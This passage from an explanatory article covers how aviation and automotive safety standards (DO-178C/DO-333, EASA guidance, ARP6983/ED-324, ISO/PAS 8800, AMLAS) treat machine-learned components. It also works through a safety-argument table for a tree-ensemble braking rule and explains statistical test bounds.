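A monitor can't detect conditions that the model has no input for. EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats this domain as the definition of the model's input space. For a car, however, the domain would also specify dry roads, and a monitor can't detect ice from distance and speed alone. If the stopping distance assumes a dry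 road, the system needs another sensor or a rule based on the worst road the car may drive on.

### What the standards give credit for

DO-178C sorts airborne software into levels A to E by how serious a failure would be, and more serious levels require more evidence. Its formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets a developer use proofs in place of some of the reviews and tests. The developer has to express the requirement and the thing verified in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify that the method is sound, and state and justify every assumption. A proof about source code counts for the compiled program only if the developer shows that compilation preserves the property. Some tests on the real hardware are necessary even then.

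A proof about a tree ensemble fits these conditions well. Trees have an exact meaning, and abstraction-refinement has a short soundness proof. Traceability is harder, because DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can do that for a learned threshold. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted some machine-learned functions, such as a classifier for runway signs, into the conventional process up to level C. For higher levels, they expect developers to need a separate framework for AI.

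Regulators and industry are still writing that framework. In December 2026 it stands as follows:

- **EASA's rules.** EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. It published the proposal in November 2025. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period ended in March, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.
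- **EASA's guidance.** A concept paper sets out what developers should demonstrate. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue in June, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August.
- **The industry standard.** The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983, also known as ED-324, on aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) still gave June 2026 as the publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the responsible working group, lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting material to follow in June 2027.
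- **Cars.** ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. It builds on the existing standards for electronic faults and for hazards that arise without any fault, and it asks for a structured assurance argument. A "PAS" is a preliminary document that ISO later turns into a full standard or withdraws.
- **AMLAS.** This free method from the University of York, published in 2021, is not a standard. It leads a developer through six stages, from the system's safety requirements to deployment, with a template for the argument at each. Formal proofs belong to the fifth, model verification.

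None of these prescribes a particular verifier. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, does offer some precedent. It found that formal methods can provide evidence of a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The model studied was a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. Its output goes to maintenance staff on the ground, so a mistake is less urgent than in a cockpit.

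EASA's guidance also stresses that data must cover the operational design domain and follow the expected distribution. Stefani and colleagues note that EASA suggests statistical tests to check this but no numerical thresholds. A proof about a tree ensemble partly avoids the problem, since it holds for every input in the domain and uses no test data. The developer still needs representative data to claim that the model is accurate or to estimate how often a known fault will occur.

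### A safety argument for the braking rule

In aviation, researchers have written an argument for the combination of neural network and lookup table described above, using a diagram notation that links each claim to its evidence. The braking rule gives a smaller example. The car in the opening example breaks the rule at low speed, so suppose the developer corrects this by raising the first tree's value for near obstacles from 0.9 to 1.1. The hazard is that the car hits a stationary obstacle. Assume a dry road, speeds of up to 16 metres per second, and a total delay of 0.2 seconds between a reading and the start of braking.

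| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Braking from 20 metres prevents the collision | The car travels 3.2 metres during the delay and 16 while braking, 19.2 in total; track tests | Wet roads, moving obstacles |
| The model brakes for every distance up to 20 metres and every speed up to 16 | Output bounds give a lowest score of 0.55, and the car brakes from 0.5 | Errors in the verifier |
| The code in the car makes the same decisions | Round-trip check; runs on the car's processor around every threshold | Hardware faults |
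| The measured distance is at most 0.8 metres too long | Sensor tests | Dirt, rain, ageing sensors |
| The car reacts safely to missing or out-of-range readings | A monitor in front of the model, with its own tests | Faults in the monitor |

The numbers in different rows depend on one another. The limit of 0.8 metres in the fourth row is the 20 metres minus the 19.2 metres in the first. If tests showed that the sensor could be off by a metre, the first claim would fail at 16 metres per second, even though no row about the model had changed. The developer could then lower the permitted speed to 15.9 metres per second, or retrain the model to brake earlier and verify it again.

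The table also leaves out the hazard of unnecessary braking. A model that always braked would satisfy all five claims, but the driver behind might run into the car. The argument therefore needs a second rule, for example that the car must not brake when the nearest obstacle is more than 100 metres away. The corrected model violates this rule. Above 15 metres per second, the two trees give 0.6 and 0.7 at any distance over 20 metres, so the score is 0.65 and the car brakes even on an empty road. A verifier finds this violation at once, but only if someone has thought to specify the rule.

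Every retraining invalidates the second and third rows, so the developer has to repeat those checks for each new version. The first, fourth and fifth rows remain valid as long as the vehicle, its sensors and the verified ranges stay the same.

### Where no proof is available

Testing is valuable when a requirement has no formal statement or a proof never finishes. A test drive exercises the sensors, code, processor and brakes together, and it can reveal a fault that nobody thought to rule out in the specification. Labelled test images remain the main evidence that a perception model recognises what it should.

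When there are few possible inputs, testing all of them can replace the proof. If the car's sensors report distance and speed only in steps of 0.1, the region from 0 to 20 metres and 0 to 16 metres per second contains 201 × 161 = 32,361 possible readings. An engineer can run the compiled code on all of them in seconds. For those readings, the result is as conclusive as a verifier's proof, and it doesn't require an argument about rounding.

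Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani accept that formal verification will not always succeed for larger input spaces, but they object to replacing it with random sampling. In their view, a safety case should rest on samples only if there is a clear mathematical relation between the samples and the property.

Statistics does supply such a relation, although it supports a weaker claim. If N independent tests, drawn at random from real operating conditions, all succeed, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3/N. After 3,000 successful tests, that bound is 0.1%. For a function that may fail only once in a billion uses, the developer would need about 3 billion successful tests, and would have to start again after any change to the model.

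Proof and testing work better together. Suppose a verifier proves the rule for most of the domain but runs out of time on the rest, and field data show that at most 1% of real inputs fall into the undecided part. If 3,000 random tests from that part all succeed, its failure rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, and the overall failure rate is below 1% of that, or 0.001%. Testing alone would need 300,000 successes to support the same figure. The 1% must be a share of real inputs, not of the domain's volume, and it is itself uncertain.
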